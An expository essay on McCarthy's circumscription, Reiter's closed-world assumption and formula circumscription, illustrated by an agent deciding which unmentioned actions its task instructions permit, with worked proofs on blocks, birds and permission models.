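# Circumscription as a rule for reading what a task description leaves unsaid

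## What is an agent to conclude when its task description does not mention an action?

Circumscription is a formal rule for jumping to conclusions on incomplete information. John McCarthy proposed it in *Circumscription* (1980) for computer programs that store their knowledge as sentences of logic and infer from them what to do. Roughly, the rule lets a program assume that the only things with a certain property are those that the known facts require to have it. This is a form of non-monotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. McCarthy had everyday practical knowledge in mind, such as when a boat will get you across a river. It is a separate question whether the rule can also settle what an agent may do when its instructions don't cover an action.

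Suppose an agent (a person or a program) is told, "You may delete the temporary files. Do not touch the archive." While working, the agent finds a configuration file it could read and realizes it could also email the client about the clean-up. Both actions are cases of specification silence, meaning that the task description neither permits nor forbids them.

An agent can read the silence in two blunt ways. One is default-deny, which forbids any action the description does not permit. Under this reading the agent sends no email, which is probably what the writer of the instruction would want. But it is also forbidden to read the configuration file, which may well contain the location of the temporary files. The agent then either can't do the one job it is permitted to do or guesses at the location, which is worse. Applied consistently, this reading forbids even listing the contents of a directory.

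On the default-permit reading, an action is permitted unless the description forbids it. This removes the problem with the configuration file. But it also permits the email, as well as emailing the client a copy of the configuration file, including its passwords, because the writer never thought to forbid that.

Neither reading fits the two sentences well. If everything unmentioned is forbidden, the ban on touching the archive matters only if some temporary files are inside it. If everything unmentioned is allowed, there was no need to permit the deletion. Someone who writes both sentences presumably holds neither reading in its pure form.

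### The bridge and the leak

McCarthy illustrates the problem of what a description leaves unsaid with an old puzzle, in the section of his paper headed *Missionaries and Cannibals*. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowboat that holds two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the cannibals eat the missionaries there. The task is to find a safe schedule of crossings. Saul Amarel had already shown how to write each stage as three digits, for the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats still on the starting bank. The solver then has to get from 331 to 000, and eleven crossings are enough.

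Here McCarthy wanted to know what justifies going from the English text to Amarel's digits, not how to find the crossings. Some of what the text omits is easy to supply. It does not state that rowing leaves the number of cannibals unchanged, or anything else about how boats work, but a program could store this common knowledge.

The rest of what the description leaves unsaid is harder to settle. Someone solving a river-crossing puzzle might suggest walking half a mile upstream and crossing by the bridge. When you point out that the puzzle mentions no bridge, he replies, "they don't say there isn't a bridge". If you rule out bridges, he proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse, then having the others hang on to the outside of the boat while two row. When you give up and tell him the official solution, he objects that the boat might have a leak or no oars, and after you rule those out, that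 there might be a sea monster.

McCarthy uses circumscription to rule out two kinds of unmentioned things: extra options, such as a bridge or a helicopter, and hidden obstacles, such as a leak in the boat or a sea monster. Common sense assumes that both are absent, but assuming there is no bridge leaves the travellers with one fewer way to cross, while assuming there is no leak lets them use the boat. So the habit of assuming that unmentioned things are absent can either restrict or permit an action, depending on which things are assumed absent. For the agent with the temporary files, the email is ruled out if the agent assumes that there are no permissions beyond the stated one, but allowed if it assumes that there are no prohibitions beyond the stated one.

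McCarthy raises an obvious objection to assuming that unmentioned things are absent. The puzzle doesn't mention oars, so the program would conclude that there are none and that the boat can't be used. His answer is to change what the program assumes to be absent. Common knowledge includes the fact that a boat can cross a river unless something is wrong with it or something else prevents its use. A lack of oars is one such obstacle, so the program assumes there is no such lack. This requires treating "something wrong with the boat" as a kind of thing, which some philosophers will dislike. McCarthy challenges them to express "Besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat" in any other way. I would put more weight on the choice of what to assume absent, because it determines whether the program concludes that the boat can be used.

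He also rejects the easy fix of adding a sentence to the puzzle stating that the boat is the only way across and that nothing can go wrong with it. He calls this cheating because people do not need that sentence. A version with no loopholes might just be Amarel's digits written out in English.

### Two lists that nobody can finish

The hidden obstacles are an instance of the qualification problem, which is that the conditions for an action to succeed can never be fully listed. McCarthy notes that to cross in a rowboat, you need oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. Anyone can think of further conditions, and a rule that included them all would be nearly impossible to apply. Deleting a file has the same problem, since the file may be locked, the disk may be read-only, or another program may have the file open. McCarthy shortens the list to one clause by saying that the boat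 works unless something prevents it. He concedes that, taken literally, this comes close to saying only that a tool works unless it doesn't. The clause is still useful in practice because it suggests making a plan that uses the tool, and circumscription then supplies the assumption that nothing prevents the tool from working.

The frame problem is how to specify what an action leaves unchanged without listing it all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. If a red object in the house is painted blue and then moved to the garden, we can deduce from these rules that it is now in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because the rules don't exclude the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. We could add a rule for each such non-effect,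 but with M actions and N properties that takes almost M × N extra rules. It would be better to have a general presumption that things stay as they were unless there is evidence to the contrary. The agent relies on this presumption when it assumes that deleting a temporary file leaves the archive intact.

The qualification problem concerns whether an action will work, and the frame problem concerns what else it will change. Neither concerns permission. The bridge example is also about what exists, but the configuration file and the client certainly exist, and the agent is unsure only about what it may do with them. To apply McCarthy's treatment to the agent, someone has to decide to treat permissions, or prohibitions, as things that can be absent, as a bridge can.

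### Why deduction does not fill the gap

It is tempting to think that a better set of axioms would deliver the missing conclusions by ordinary logic. McCarthy's argument against this turns on a property called monotonicity. Let A be a collection of sentences and let B contain all of A, perhaps with more besides. Then, writing ⊢ for "one can prove":

if A ⊢ q and A ⊆ B, then B ⊢ q.

If B contains every sentence in A, then whatever follows from A also follows from B, because a proof from A uses only sentences that are also in B. Models show the same thing. A model of A is a complete way the world could be in which every sentence in A is true, and q follows from A when q is true in every model of A. Adding sentences can only rule out models, so q is still true in all that remain.

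Everyday reasoning does not behave like this. The standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) also uses, takes two lines:

- Birds usually fly, and Tweety is a bird. Conclusion: Tweety flies.
- Birds usually fly, and Tweety is a bird and a penguin. The conclusion is gone.

The second line contains everything in the first, and still we take the conclusion back.

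By ordinary logic, the river puzzle does not imply that there is no bridge. If it did, adding the sentence "there is a bridge a mile upstream" would make the text contradict itself, and it doesn't. The same reasoning applies to the agent's instruction. A supervisor could later add either "You may email the client" or "Do not email the client", and she would be giving more detail, not contradicting herself. The original two sentences therefore imply neither that the email is forbidden nor that it is permitted, so the agent needs some additional rule to adopt either the default-deny or the default-permit reading.

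McCarthy gives two reasons not to use probabilities instead of circumscription and call a bridge merely unlikely. The first is that no one could seriously assign a probability to the situation with the cannibals, so no one could assign one to a bridge given that situation. The second, more important reason is that people settle on the normal interpretation before they have thought of bridges or sea monsters, so they don't yet have a set of possibilities to assign probabilities to. His argument seems right for obstacles that nobody has thought of, but it is less convincing for the email. People give instructions about files every day, so one could at least in principle find out how often they mind an unrequested email. An agent that is wondering whether to send one has also already thought of the possibility.

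### The closed-world assumption

The simplest additional rule is older than circumscription. Raymond Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, called it the closed-world assumption. Under this rule, you assume that a basic fact is false if you cannot prove it. In his example, an airline's database has no entry for an Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, so you conclude that flight 103 does not fly that route.

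A second example shows how many facts the assumption lets us leave unwritten. A small database has four teachers, three students, and four entries recording who teaches whom. Only teachers a and b have an entry for student B, so intuitively c and d do not teach B. This does not follow in ordinary logic, because a missing entry proves nothing. To derive it, you would have to write down the eight negative facts as well. Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* (1978) points out that in a realistic database the negative facts far outnumber the positive ones. An airline database would have to state that Air Canada does not directly connect Toronto with Bombay, or Moscow with Bombay, and so on for every other unconnected pair of cities.

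An agent might read a task description like a flight schedule, assuming that whatever it cannot prove from the list is false. This assumption gives opposite answers depending on which list the agent takes to be complete. Suppose the description lists one permitted action, deleting the temporary files, and one forbidden action. Emailing the client is on neither list. If the agent takes the list of permitted actions to be complete, emailing is not permitted, which is the default-deny reading. If it takes the list of forbidden actions to be complete, emailing is not forbidden, which is the default-permit reading.

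Taking both to be complete is worse. If the agent also accepts the seemingly harmless axiom that every action is either permitted or forbidden, it has a contradiction, because the email has just come out as neither. Reiter illustrated this kind of failure with a database whose only content is "a has property P or b has property P". Neither alternative can be proved, so under the closed-world assumption both are false, which contradicts the database. He proved that the assumption cannot introduce a contradiction into a consistent database if none of its rules, written as a list of alternatives, contains more than one positive alternative, but "permitted or forbidden" contains two. Circumscription avoids this particular contradiction because it uses minimal models, those in which as few things as possible have the property, and a minimal model of Reiter's database needs only one of a and b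 to have it.

Reiter also said that the assumption requires a database with no gaps. If nobody knew whether Air Canada flies directly from Vancouver to Chicago, a missing entry would be no reason to think that it doesn't. A flight schedule normally meets this condition because the airline means to list every flight. It's hard to see how a two-sentence instruction could meet it, since someone who writes "You may delete the temporary files" isn't claiming to have listed everything the agent may do.

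Failure to prove something can also lead to a positive conclusion. In the 1978 paper, Reiter calls the closed-world assumption the dual of a default for the frame problem, under which any fact still holds after an action unless one can prove that it doesn't. With the closed-world assumption, we conclude that a flight doesn't exist because we can't prove that it does, while with the frame default, we conclude that a moved object is still blue because we can't prove that its colour changed.

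### Puzzles and river banks

McCarthy did not claim that conclusions of this kind are safe. He observes in *Missionaries and Cannibals* that puzzles come with a convention: nothing exists in them beyond what the text mentions and what follows from the text together with common knowledge. Circumscription makes that convention explicit, and the man with the bridge breaks it. But if you met six people with this problem at a real river, you would treat the absence of a bridge as a hypothesis. So circumscription seems to be a "rule of inference" in puzzles and a "rule of conjecture" in life.

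In *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, another part of the same paper, McCarthy states the conjecture: the facts taken into account include all the relevant ones. He leaves open what a program should do with a plan that rests on such a conjecture. It might carry the plan out immediately or first look for further facts that would change it.

The agent with the temporary files has no agreement with the writer about what silence means, so "the email is forbidden" and "the email is permitted" are both guesses about what two short sentences left out. Wrongly holding back the email is easier to correct, because the agent can send it an hour later but can't take it back once the client has read it. The agent can also look for further facts, which could be as simple as asking the person who wrote the instruction.

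## How does circumscription turn silence into a "no"?

Under the closed-world assumption, the agent considers basic facts one at a time and denies each one it can't prove. Under circumscription, it considers the whole set of things that have some property and checks whether a smaller set would fit the same sentences. If so, it concludes that the extra members don't have the property. When the property is "permitted", the agent concludes that it may not take an action the instructions never mention.

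### The 1980 formula

Suppose A is a sentence that uses the predicate P, which might be "is a block" or "is permitted". Let Φ be any condition that the language can express, and write A(Φ) for the sentence that results from putting Φ in place of P throughout A. McCarthy defines the circumscription of P in A as the collection of all sentences of this form:

[A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x))] → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

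Here ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", and ∀x means "for every x". The square brackets contain two conditions, that Φ satisfies whatever A requires of P and that everything with Φ also has P. For any predicate Φ that meets both, the formula implies that everything with P also has Φ, so Φ and P are true of exactly the same things.

There is one such sentence for each choice of Φ. A program adds these sentences to A and then reasons by ordinary logic, which is why McCarthy denied that circumscription is a "non-monotonic logic". A new fact can cancel an old conclusion only because A appears in the formula, so changing A changes the sentences the program reasons from.

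The formula needs both conditions. TU Dresden's *Introduction to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2017) illustrates the first with a Φ that is true of nothing. Such a Φ always meets the second condition, since it can't be true of anything that P isn't true of. If the second condition were enough, you would conclude that there are no blocks, even from a sentence that names two of them. McCarthy added the second condition after suggestions from Ashok Chandra and Patrick Hayes in 1979, because without it any sentence like "a is a block or b is a block" leads to a contradiction.

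### Three blocks, and one block or another

McCarthy's first example is the sentence "a is a block, b is a block, and c is a block". In ordinary logic, there could still be other blocks. To circumscribe "block", we take Φ(x) to be "x is a, or x is b, or x is c". The first condition then requires that a, b and c each be one of a, b and c, which is trivially true. The second requires that anything identical to a, b or c be a block, which the sentence states. Both conditions hold, so the formula yields "every block is a, b or c".

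If we add "d is a block", the first condition also requires d to be identical to a, b or c, and the facts don't show that it is. The program can therefore no longer derive that a, b and c are the only blocks.

The second example is "a is a block or b is a block". Let Φ(x) be "x is a". The first condition holds because a is identical to a. The second amounts to "a is a block", which the example doesn't establish, so we can conclude only that if a is a block, it is the only one. Letting Φ(x) be "x is b" similarly shows that if b is a block, it is the only one. Since at least one of them is a block, either a is the only block or b is.

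Without the second condition, the program would derive both that every block is a and that every block is b. If a and b are different things, then there can be no blocks, which contradicts the original sentence.

In *Completeness Results for Circumscription*, Perlis and Minker add the premise that a and b are different, which lets them derive that at least one of the two is not a block. Without that premise, a and b might be two names for the same block. An agent needs the same kind of premise about its actions. It can't infer from "only deleting the temporary files is permitted" that emailing the client is not permitted unless it knows that emailing the client and deleting the files are different actions.

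Instructions often contain general rules as well as lists. Perlis and Minker discuss an example from Reiter in which b has property Q, and everything with Q also has P. Taking Φ to be Q, circumscription gives the converse, that everything with P has Q. So from "you may delete any temporary file", with permission to delete as the minimized property, an agent would conclude that it may delete only temporary files. In *Circumscription Implies Predicate Completion (Sometimes)*, Reiter (1982) proved more generally that circumscribing P makes the stated sufficient conditions for P necessary as well, provided that each sentence, written as a list of alternatives, has at most one alternative that affirms P.

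Circumscription can rule out more than this. Lee and Lin (2007), in *Loop Formulas for Circumscription*, consider the sentence "p if and only if q". Each is a sufficient condition for the other, so making those conditions necessary adds nothing, and both may still be true. Circumscribing p and q together makes both false. Suppose the agent is told that it may phone the client exactly when it may email her, and nothing else about either permission. Circumscribing both permissions then means it may do neither, because each depends only on the other.

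### Why the formula picks out the smallest models

The extension of a predicate in a model is the set of things it is true of in that model. McCarthy calls a model M a submodel of N in P if both contain the same things, all predicates other than P have the same extensions in both, and the extension of P in M is contained in its extension in N. A model of A is minimal in P if no other model of A is a submodel of it in P. A minimally entails a sentence q if q is true in all of A's minimal models.

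In an example from the TU Dresden course, a world contains four objects, and the only given sentence is that a and b are blocks. Suppose a is object 1, b is object 2, and the blocks are objects 1, 2 and 3. This is a model, but not a minimal one, because object 3 could stop being a block without making the sentence false. The model is minimal when only objects 1 and 2 are blocks, because removing either would make the sentence false.

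By McCarthy's soundness theorem, every instance of the formula is true in every model of A that is minimal in P. Therefore, anything a program derives by circumscribing P is true in all of these minimal models.

The proof is by contradiction. Let M be a minimal model, and let Φ be a condition that meets both requirements in the square brackets. By the second requirement, everything with Φ in M also has P. Suppose the formula's conclusion is false, so that something has P but not Φ. Then the things with Φ are a strictly smaller set than the things with P. Let M′ be a model exactly like M except that P is true of only the things with Φ. Since A(Φ) is true in M, A is true in M′. So M′ is a model of A with a smaller extension for P, which is impossible because M is minimal.

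The converse of the theorem fails in general, since a sentence can be true in all minimal models without being derivable from the formula. The formula compares P only with conditions that the language can express, while minimality rules out every smaller extension, including those the language cannot describe. Arithmetic is an example. McCarthy circumscribes "natural number" in two axioms, that 0 is a natural number and that the successor of a natural number is one too, and gets essentially the principle of mathematical induction. But Perlis and Minker, following Martin Davis, point out that in the minimal models of arithmetic the natural numbers are exactly the ordinary ones, and no axiom system of the usual mechanical kind proves all the truths about those.

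This gap need not matter for an agent with a short list of actions. Perlis and Minker proved that a statement can be derived exactly when it is true in all minimal models, provided the facts limit how many things can have the minimized property. Their proof for finite models uses conditions of the form "x is this, or x is that", as McCarthy did for the blocks. In such a case, the agent can list the models and look for the minimal ones.

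### Two stated actions and two silent ones

The agent's instruction was, "You may delete the temporary files. Do not touch the archive." It does not mention reading the configuration file or emailing the client. Assume that these are four different actions, that there are no others, and that "do not touch" means "touching is not permitted". With ¬ for "not", the instruction becomes:

permitted(delete) ∧ ¬permitted(archive)

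This settles two of the four actions. Each of the other two could be permitted or not, so there are four models.

| Model | Delete files | Touch archive | Read configuration file | Email client | Models with fewer permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | permitted | not permitted | not permitted | not permitted | none |
| 2 | permitted | not permitted | permitted | not permitted | 1 |
| 3 | permitted | not permitted | not permitted | permitted | 1 |
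| 4 | permitted | not permitted | permitted | permitted | 1, 2 and 3 |

Only model 1 is minimal, and in it the agent may neither read the file nor send the email. The formula gives the same answer if Φ(x) is "x is deleting the temporary files". Deleting these files satisfies Φ, touching the archive does not, and everything that satisfies Φ is permitted, so the formula implies that deleting them is the only permitted action. Circumscription is a general rule, and here it produces the default-deny reading.

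Suppose the supervisor adds, "You may read the configuration file." This rules out models 1 and 3. Of the two that remain, model 2 has fewer permissions, so it is now the only minimal model. The agent withdraws its conclusion that it may not read the file but still concludes that it may not email the client.

Under circumscription, a conclusion has to be true only in the minimal models, so ruling out models can cancel a conclusion, which cannot happen in ordinary logic. Model 2 was always possible, but it wasn't minimal while model 1 remained. Once model 1 is ruled out, model 2 becomes minimal, and reading the file is permitted in it.

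The ban on touching the archive does not affect this result. Without it, there would be eight models instead of four, but model 1 would still be the only minimal one. If the supervisor wrote only "Do not touch the archive", the agent would conclude that it may do nothing at all, which few people who give that instruction would mean. The TU Dresden course works through a case of this form, in which the only given fact is that a does not have property p. Circumscribing p then yields that nothing has it.

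The denial also covers actions that nobody has named. McCarthy compares circumscription with systems that assume each individual block is not on block a unless told that it is. Such a system can rule out blocks one by one, but it cannot conclude that there are no blocks on a, whereas circumscription can. Likewise, "only deleting the temporary files is permitted" rules out every other action, including any the agent has yet to think of. The formula does not need the table's assumption that there are only four actions.

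Circumscription denies only what the given sentences don't imply. This makes it a little more flexible than denying everything the instructions don't mention, which would stop the agent from looking up where the temporary files are. Suppose the agent's background knowledge includes the rule "if you may do something, you may also do whatever it requires" and the fact that deleting the files requires reading the configuration file. Permission to read the configuration file then follows by ordinary logic from permission to delete the files, and minimizing "permitted" can't remove it.

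One of McCarthy's block examples has the same structure. A block is above any block it is on, and if one block is above a second, which is above a third, the first is above the third. If we circumscribe "above", one block is above another only if a chain of blocks, each resting on the next, connects them. The rule about means would likewise extend the agent's permission along a chain of required steps and no further. But someone has to write the rule, and as it stands it is probably too permissive, because it would let the agent use a colleague's password if that were the only way to delete the files.

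### The same step applied to obstacles

In McCarthy's longest block example, a program plans to move block a onto block c. It has a rule that the move will work unless something prevents it, and a list of three things that can: one of the two is not a block, something is on top of one of them, or a is too heavy. The example minimizes "prevents" and concludes that the move can go ahead.

The program circumscribes "prevents" and takes Φ to be true of nothing. The first condition then reduces to checking that a and c are blocks, that nothing is on top of either, and that a is not too heavy. If all of these hold, nothing prevents the move. It is given that a and c are blocks. To establish that their tops are clear, the program also circumscribes "on". The only stated fact about position is that a is on b, so the program concludes that nothing is on a or c. It may also need circumscription to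 conclude that a is not too heavy, on the assumption that the facts would show it if a were.

So a decision to go ahead can depend on several such assumptions, each only as reliable as the program's search for relevant facts. McCarthy expected that a program would need subject-specific heuristics for deciding which circumscriptions to make and when to take them back. Etherington, in *Reasoning with incomplete information*, argues that formal systems of this kind can also be used to specify and evaluate programs that work by other means. A designer could then compare an agent's decisions with what circumscription yields, even if the agent makes them in a quite different way.

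McCarthy also notes that the results depend on which predicates express the facts. One can describe the same arrangement of blocks using "on", "above", or their heights and positions, and circumscription can give different results for each. He compares choosing the predicates to choosing a coordinate system in physics, but the choice matters more for an agent than this comparison suggests. A physicist who changes coordinates gets the same orbit, but if the supervisor's sentences use "forbidden" and the agent minimizes that instead of "permitted", the verdict on the email changes.

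### An "or" in the instructions

Suppose a colleague tells the agent, "The supervisor agreed that we may email the client or that we may phone her, but I forget which." The closed-world assumption fails here, as it did on Reiter's two-alternative database, because the agent denies each permission separately and so contradicts the colleague.

Circumscription compares whole sets of permissions. If we ignore the other actions, three sets fit the colleague's sentence: email only, phone only, and both. The first two are minimal, because removing the one permission in either set would make the sentence false. The set with both is not minimal, because the sentence would still be true if either permission were removed. *Minimal reduct for propositional circumscription* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the same two minimal models for "p or q". Lee and Lin minimize only p, with q fixed, and their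 formula simplifies to "p or q, but not both".

The agent thus avoids the contradiction, but circumscription doesn't produce a "no" about the email. Sending it is permitted in one minimal model and not in the other, so the agent can conclude neither that it may send the email nor that it may not.

Minimization has also added something to what the colleague said. The supervisor may well have agreed to both, which the colleague's sentence allows, but minimization rules that out, just as it turned "a or b is a block" into "exactly one of them is the only block". This is a fair guess if the supervisor usually grants one thing at a time, but not if she usually agrees to whatever the client finds convenient.

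### Sentences with no minimal model

Everything so far assumed that a minimal model exists, but McCarthy notes, citing Davis, that there isn't always one. Suppose the hours run on without end and the agent's instruction is, "There is an hour from which on you may always email the client." Let the minimized predicate be true of the hours when emailing is permitted. In any model, there is some hour from which permission always holds. If we withdraw permission for that hour, the instruction is still true, because permission always holds from the next hour on. So every model has a smaller one, and none is minimal.

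When a consistent instruction has no minimal models, minimal entailment becomes useless. A sentence is minimally entailed if it is true in all minimal models, so when there are none, every sentence is trivially entailed. The agent would conclude both "I may email at noon tomorrow" and "I may not", which contradict each other.

This can't happen with a finite list of actions, and Xie and colleagues describe a procedure that shows why. It starts from any model and looks for another that makes strictly fewer of the minimized statements true while leaving the fixed ones alone. It repeats this until there is none. In the original example, the agent might start from model 4, drop the permission to email, then drop the permission to read the file, and stop at model 1. Each round removes at least one permission, so the search has to end. Xie and colleagues also note that, for statements of this simple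 kind, a circumscription has a model exactly when the original formula has one.

Minimal models are also guaranteed to exist in many infinite cases. David Etherington, Robert Mercer and Raymond Reiter proved this for consistent universal sentences, and Vladimir Lifschitz later extended the result to a wider class. A sentence is universal if, once you move all its quantifiers to the front, each one is "for every" rather than "there is". The TU Dresden course states the theorem for any finite, consistent set of universal sentences.

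The reason is roughly that a counterexample to a universal sentence involves only finitely many things. Suppose the set of permitted actions is shrunk forever, and only the actions that remain at every step are kept. If this final set broke a universal sentence, a few particular actions would form a counterexample. Those actions would already have had their final status at some finite step, so the sentence would have been false then too. This argument fails for the instruction about hours because that instruction contains "there is". After each step there is still an hour from which permission holds, but if the hours are withdrawn one after another forever, none remains.

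"You may delete the temporary files", "Do not touch the archive" and rules such as "you may delete any file older than a week" are all safe. A sentence like "there is someone on the team whom you may email" falls outside the theorem about universal sentences because it contains "there is". It still causes no trouble if the team is finite.

*On the Computability of Circumscription* shows that no general method can check for a minimal model before circumscribing, because whether a set of first-order sentences has one is undecidable. Another option is to weaken the rule so that it never makes a consistent theory inconsistent. Besnard, Mercer and Moinard (1989) examine such a restricted form in *The importance of open and recursive circumscription*, but find it too weak because it misses conclusions in some important theories that ordinary circumscription handles correctly.

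### What the agent does stays fixed

The 1980 definition compares two models only if they agree on every predicate except the minimized one. This caused no problem in the table, because "permitted" was the only predicate. But an agent's instructions are supposed to affect its behaviour, so suppose we add the rule "the agent does only what is permitted".

In a model where the agent emails the client, the new rule makes the email permitted. We can't shrink the set of permissions by removing that one, because what the agent does is fixed and the rule would then be false. The model is therefore minimal. Circumscribing "permitted" now yields only that the permitted actions are deleting the temporary files and whatever else the agent does, so the agent can no longer conclude that it may not send the email.

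A theorem in the TU Dresden course shows that the problem is general. If the sentences are universal, circumscribing one predicate never yields a new fact about whether any other predicate holds of a named thing. So the agent can't derive that it will not email the client by minimizing "permitted" alone. To reach that conclusion, it must also let the facts about what it does vary while it minimizes "permitted", as McCarthy's 1986 version of circumscription allows.

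## How do formula circumscription and prioritized circumscription differ?

The 1980 version of circumscription keeps every predicate fixed except the one it minimizes, so an agent that "does only what is permitted" still can't conclude that it won't email the client. McCarthy (1986), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, lifted this restriction with formula circumscription, which lets whoever applies the rule list the predicates that may change during the minimization. If "does" is on the list along with "permitted", a model in which the agent emails the client is no longer minimal, because a smaller model exists in which the agent neither sends the email nor has permission to. In every minimal model, deleting the temporary files is the only permitted action, so the agent can conclude that it won't send the email.

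The paper also sketches prioritized circumscription, which minimizes some things before others. The difference matters when two defaults conflict. Formula circumscription treats all exceptions alike, so it often implies only that one default or the other holds. Prioritized circumscription can determine which one, if someone has ranked them.

### The 1986 formula

McCarthy had written the paper for a workshop in October 1984, and his draft (1984) defines the new rule as follows. A(P) is again the sentence that states the facts, but P is now a list of predicates, all of which may vary. E(P, x) is any formula about x, and it is what we minimize. The circumscription of E is the sentence

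A(P) ∧ ∀P′ ( [A(P′) ∧ ∀x (E(P′, x) → E(P, x))] → ∀x (E(P′, x) ↔ E(P, x)) )

where ↔ means "if and only if". P′ stands for any alternative choice of what the listed predicates are true of. The square brackets contain the same two conditions as in 1980: the alternative satisfies everything the facts require, and it makes E true of nothing new. The formula states that any such alternative makes E true of exactly the same things as before. In other words, no allowed change to the listed predicates would make E true of fewer things. Predicates that are not on the list are fixed.

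McCarthy names two changes from 1980. The first is that we can minimize any formula, not just a single predicate. He uses this for a premise the agent needed earlier, that two names stand for different things. Let e(x, y) mean that the names x and y denote the same thing. Minimizing e means assuming that names denote different things wherever the facts allow. To make this assumption only for a certain class of names, he minimizes the formula "if x and y are both in the class, then e(x, y)". The drawback is that the theory has to be about names rather than the things they name.

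The other change is the quantifier ∀P′. The 1980 rule was an infinite collection of sentences, one for each condition the language could express. The 1986 rule is a single sentence of second-order logic, which has quantifiers over predicates as well as over things, so it covers every possible extension, including those that no expression in the language describes. Its models are exactly the minimal models, as Satoh and Okamoto note in *Computing Circumscriptive Databases by Integer Programming*, citing Lifschitz. This closes the gap between the formula and the minimal models in theory, but no mechanical procedure proves all the truths of second-order logic. McCarthy saw a different advantage in the 1986 rule. The result is a sentence of the same kind as A, so we can use it as one of the facts in a further circumscription.

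He compares the new rule to a minimization problem in calculus. Someone designing a tin can to hold a given volume with as little metal as possible minimizes the surface area by choosing two variables, the radius and height. The volume is a parameter, and a different volume would give a different best can. Similarly, circumscription minimizes something by varying some predicates while holding others fixed, and the answer depends on the fixed ones.

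McCarthy complained that some of the literature wrongly assumed that non-monotonic reasoning gives every predicate its smallest extension. He thought the resulting theorems about what such reasoning can't do were irrelevant because their premises were too narrow.

### Letting "flies" vary

The smallest example that shows the difference has one default and one animal. The animal is a bird, and if it is a bird and not abnormal, it flies. Satoh and Okamoto list the three models:

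- It is abnormal and flies.
- It is normal and flies.
- It is abnormal and does not fly.

We minimize "abnormal" to try to conclude that the animal flies. If "flies" is fixed, we can compare only models that agree on whether the animal flies. We then prefer the model with a normal flier to the one with an abnormal flier, but we can't compare it with the one with an abnormal non-flier. The normal flier and abnormal non-flier models are both minimal, so we can't conclude whether the animal flies.

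If "flies" may vary, we can compare all three models, and the normal flier is the only minimal one, so we conclude that the animal flies. The two cases differ only in which predicates may vary.

### Abnormal in one respect

In the 1986 paper, McCarthy nearly always minimizes the same predicate, ab, short for "abnormal". A default such as "birds fly" becomes "a bird flies unless it is abnormal", and minimizing ab means assuming there are no more exceptions than the facts require.

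If ab applied to the bird itself, an exception to one default would block all the others about that bird. Suppose we also believe that birds normally have feathers. An ostrich is an exception to the rule about flying, so it would count as abnormal, and we could no longer conclude that it has feathers. Every object is abnormal in some way, so eventually no defaults would apply to anything.

McCarthy therefore applies ab to aspects of a thing. He writes ab(aspect2(x)) for "x is abnormal in aspect 2", where aspect 2 might concern flying, and uses a separate aspect for feathers. An ostrich can then be abnormal in aspect 2 but normal in the aspect for feathers. The aspects are abstract entities with no other role, and he concedes that their unintuitiveness is "somewhat a blemish on the theory".

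"Abnormal" need not mean rare. McCarthy illustrates this with a dispute over a bird cage. If a customer orders a cage and the builder leaves off the top, the customer can refuse to pay, even if he never said that his bird could fly. If the bird is a penguin and the customer complains that the top was a waste of money, a judge will side with the builder, because the customer should have mentioned that the bird couldn't fly. The two parties share a convention about what silence means. The convention would still work if most of the birds for which people order cages were flightless, but it would be inefficient because most customers would have to mention the exception. McCarthy also cites Jon Doyle's example, "The meeting will be on Wednesday unless another decision is explicitly made", which is a policy and involves no probabilities.

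These examples show that an agent can adopt a default and minimize exceptions for two different reasons. Exceptions may be uncommon, or the people involved may have agreed to mention them. The formula is the same in both cases, so the agent can't tell from it which reason applies, or whether either does.

### Birds and ostriches

Marvin Minsky had challenged logicians to state the facts about which birds can fly, and McCarthy's answer is a list of axioms. He works through five of them in detail:

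1. Unless a thing is abnormal in aspect 1, it does not fly.
2. Birds are abnormal in aspect 1.
3. Unless a bird is abnormal in aspect 2, it flies.
4. Ostriches are abnormal in aspect 2.
5. Unless an ostrich is abnormal in aspect 3, it does not fly.

Axiom 4 only stops us from using axiom 3 to conclude that ostriches can fly. It does not state that they can't. McCarthy calls this a "cancellation of inheritance" axiom. Axiom 2 is another, because it exempts birds from the general presumption that things don't fly. Axiom 5 then adds the default that ostriches don't fly, while allowing for an exceptional ostrich that does.

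We minimize ab, let ab and "flies" vary, and keep "bird" and "ostrich" fixed. To use the formula, we have to propose an alternative for each varied predicate. For "flies", McCarthy recommends "wishful thinking", which here means proposing the answer we want, that the fliers are the birds that aren't ostriches. For ab, we propose that the only abnormalities are aspect 1 of each bird and aspect 2 of each ostrich.

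The proposal satisfies all five axioms. Anything normal in aspect 1 is not a bird, so it is not one of the proposed fliers, as axiom 1 requires. A bird that is normal in aspect 2 is not an ostrich, so it is a flier, as axiom 3 requires. Axioms 2 and 4 hold because the proposal includes exactly the abnormalities they require. Axiom 5 holds because no ostrich is among the proposed fliers.

The formula's other condition is that the proposal adds no abnormalities. This holds because axioms 2 and 4 already imply every abnormality the proposal contains. The formula then implies that these are the only abnormalities. By the axioms, things that aren't birds are normal in aspect 1, so they don't fly. Birds that aren't ostriches are normal in aspect 2, so they fly. Ostriches are normal in aspect 3, so they don't fly. So a thing flies if and only if it is a bird and not an ostrich.

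The last step also needs an axiom that all these aspects are different. If aspect 1 and aspect 2 of a canary were the same, by axiom 2 the canary would be abnormal in both, and we couldn't use axiom 3 to show that it flies.

Jussi Ketonen's interactive proof checker, EKL, accepted the argument in 21 steps. EKL could not perform circumscription, so McCarthy entered the circumscription as an assumption, which he thought appropriate for a rule of conjecture. The exercise revealed bugs in his axioms. At the time, he knew of no program that reasoned with circumscription.

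Adding another kind of flightless bird, or another kind of flier such as bats, takes two more axioms, one to cancel the default and one to replace it. This is little work, but whoever writes the cancellation axiom has to know which more general default it cancels. McCarthy doubted that people reason like this, since when we say that birds fly, we don't usually think of ourselves as overriding a default that things don't fly.

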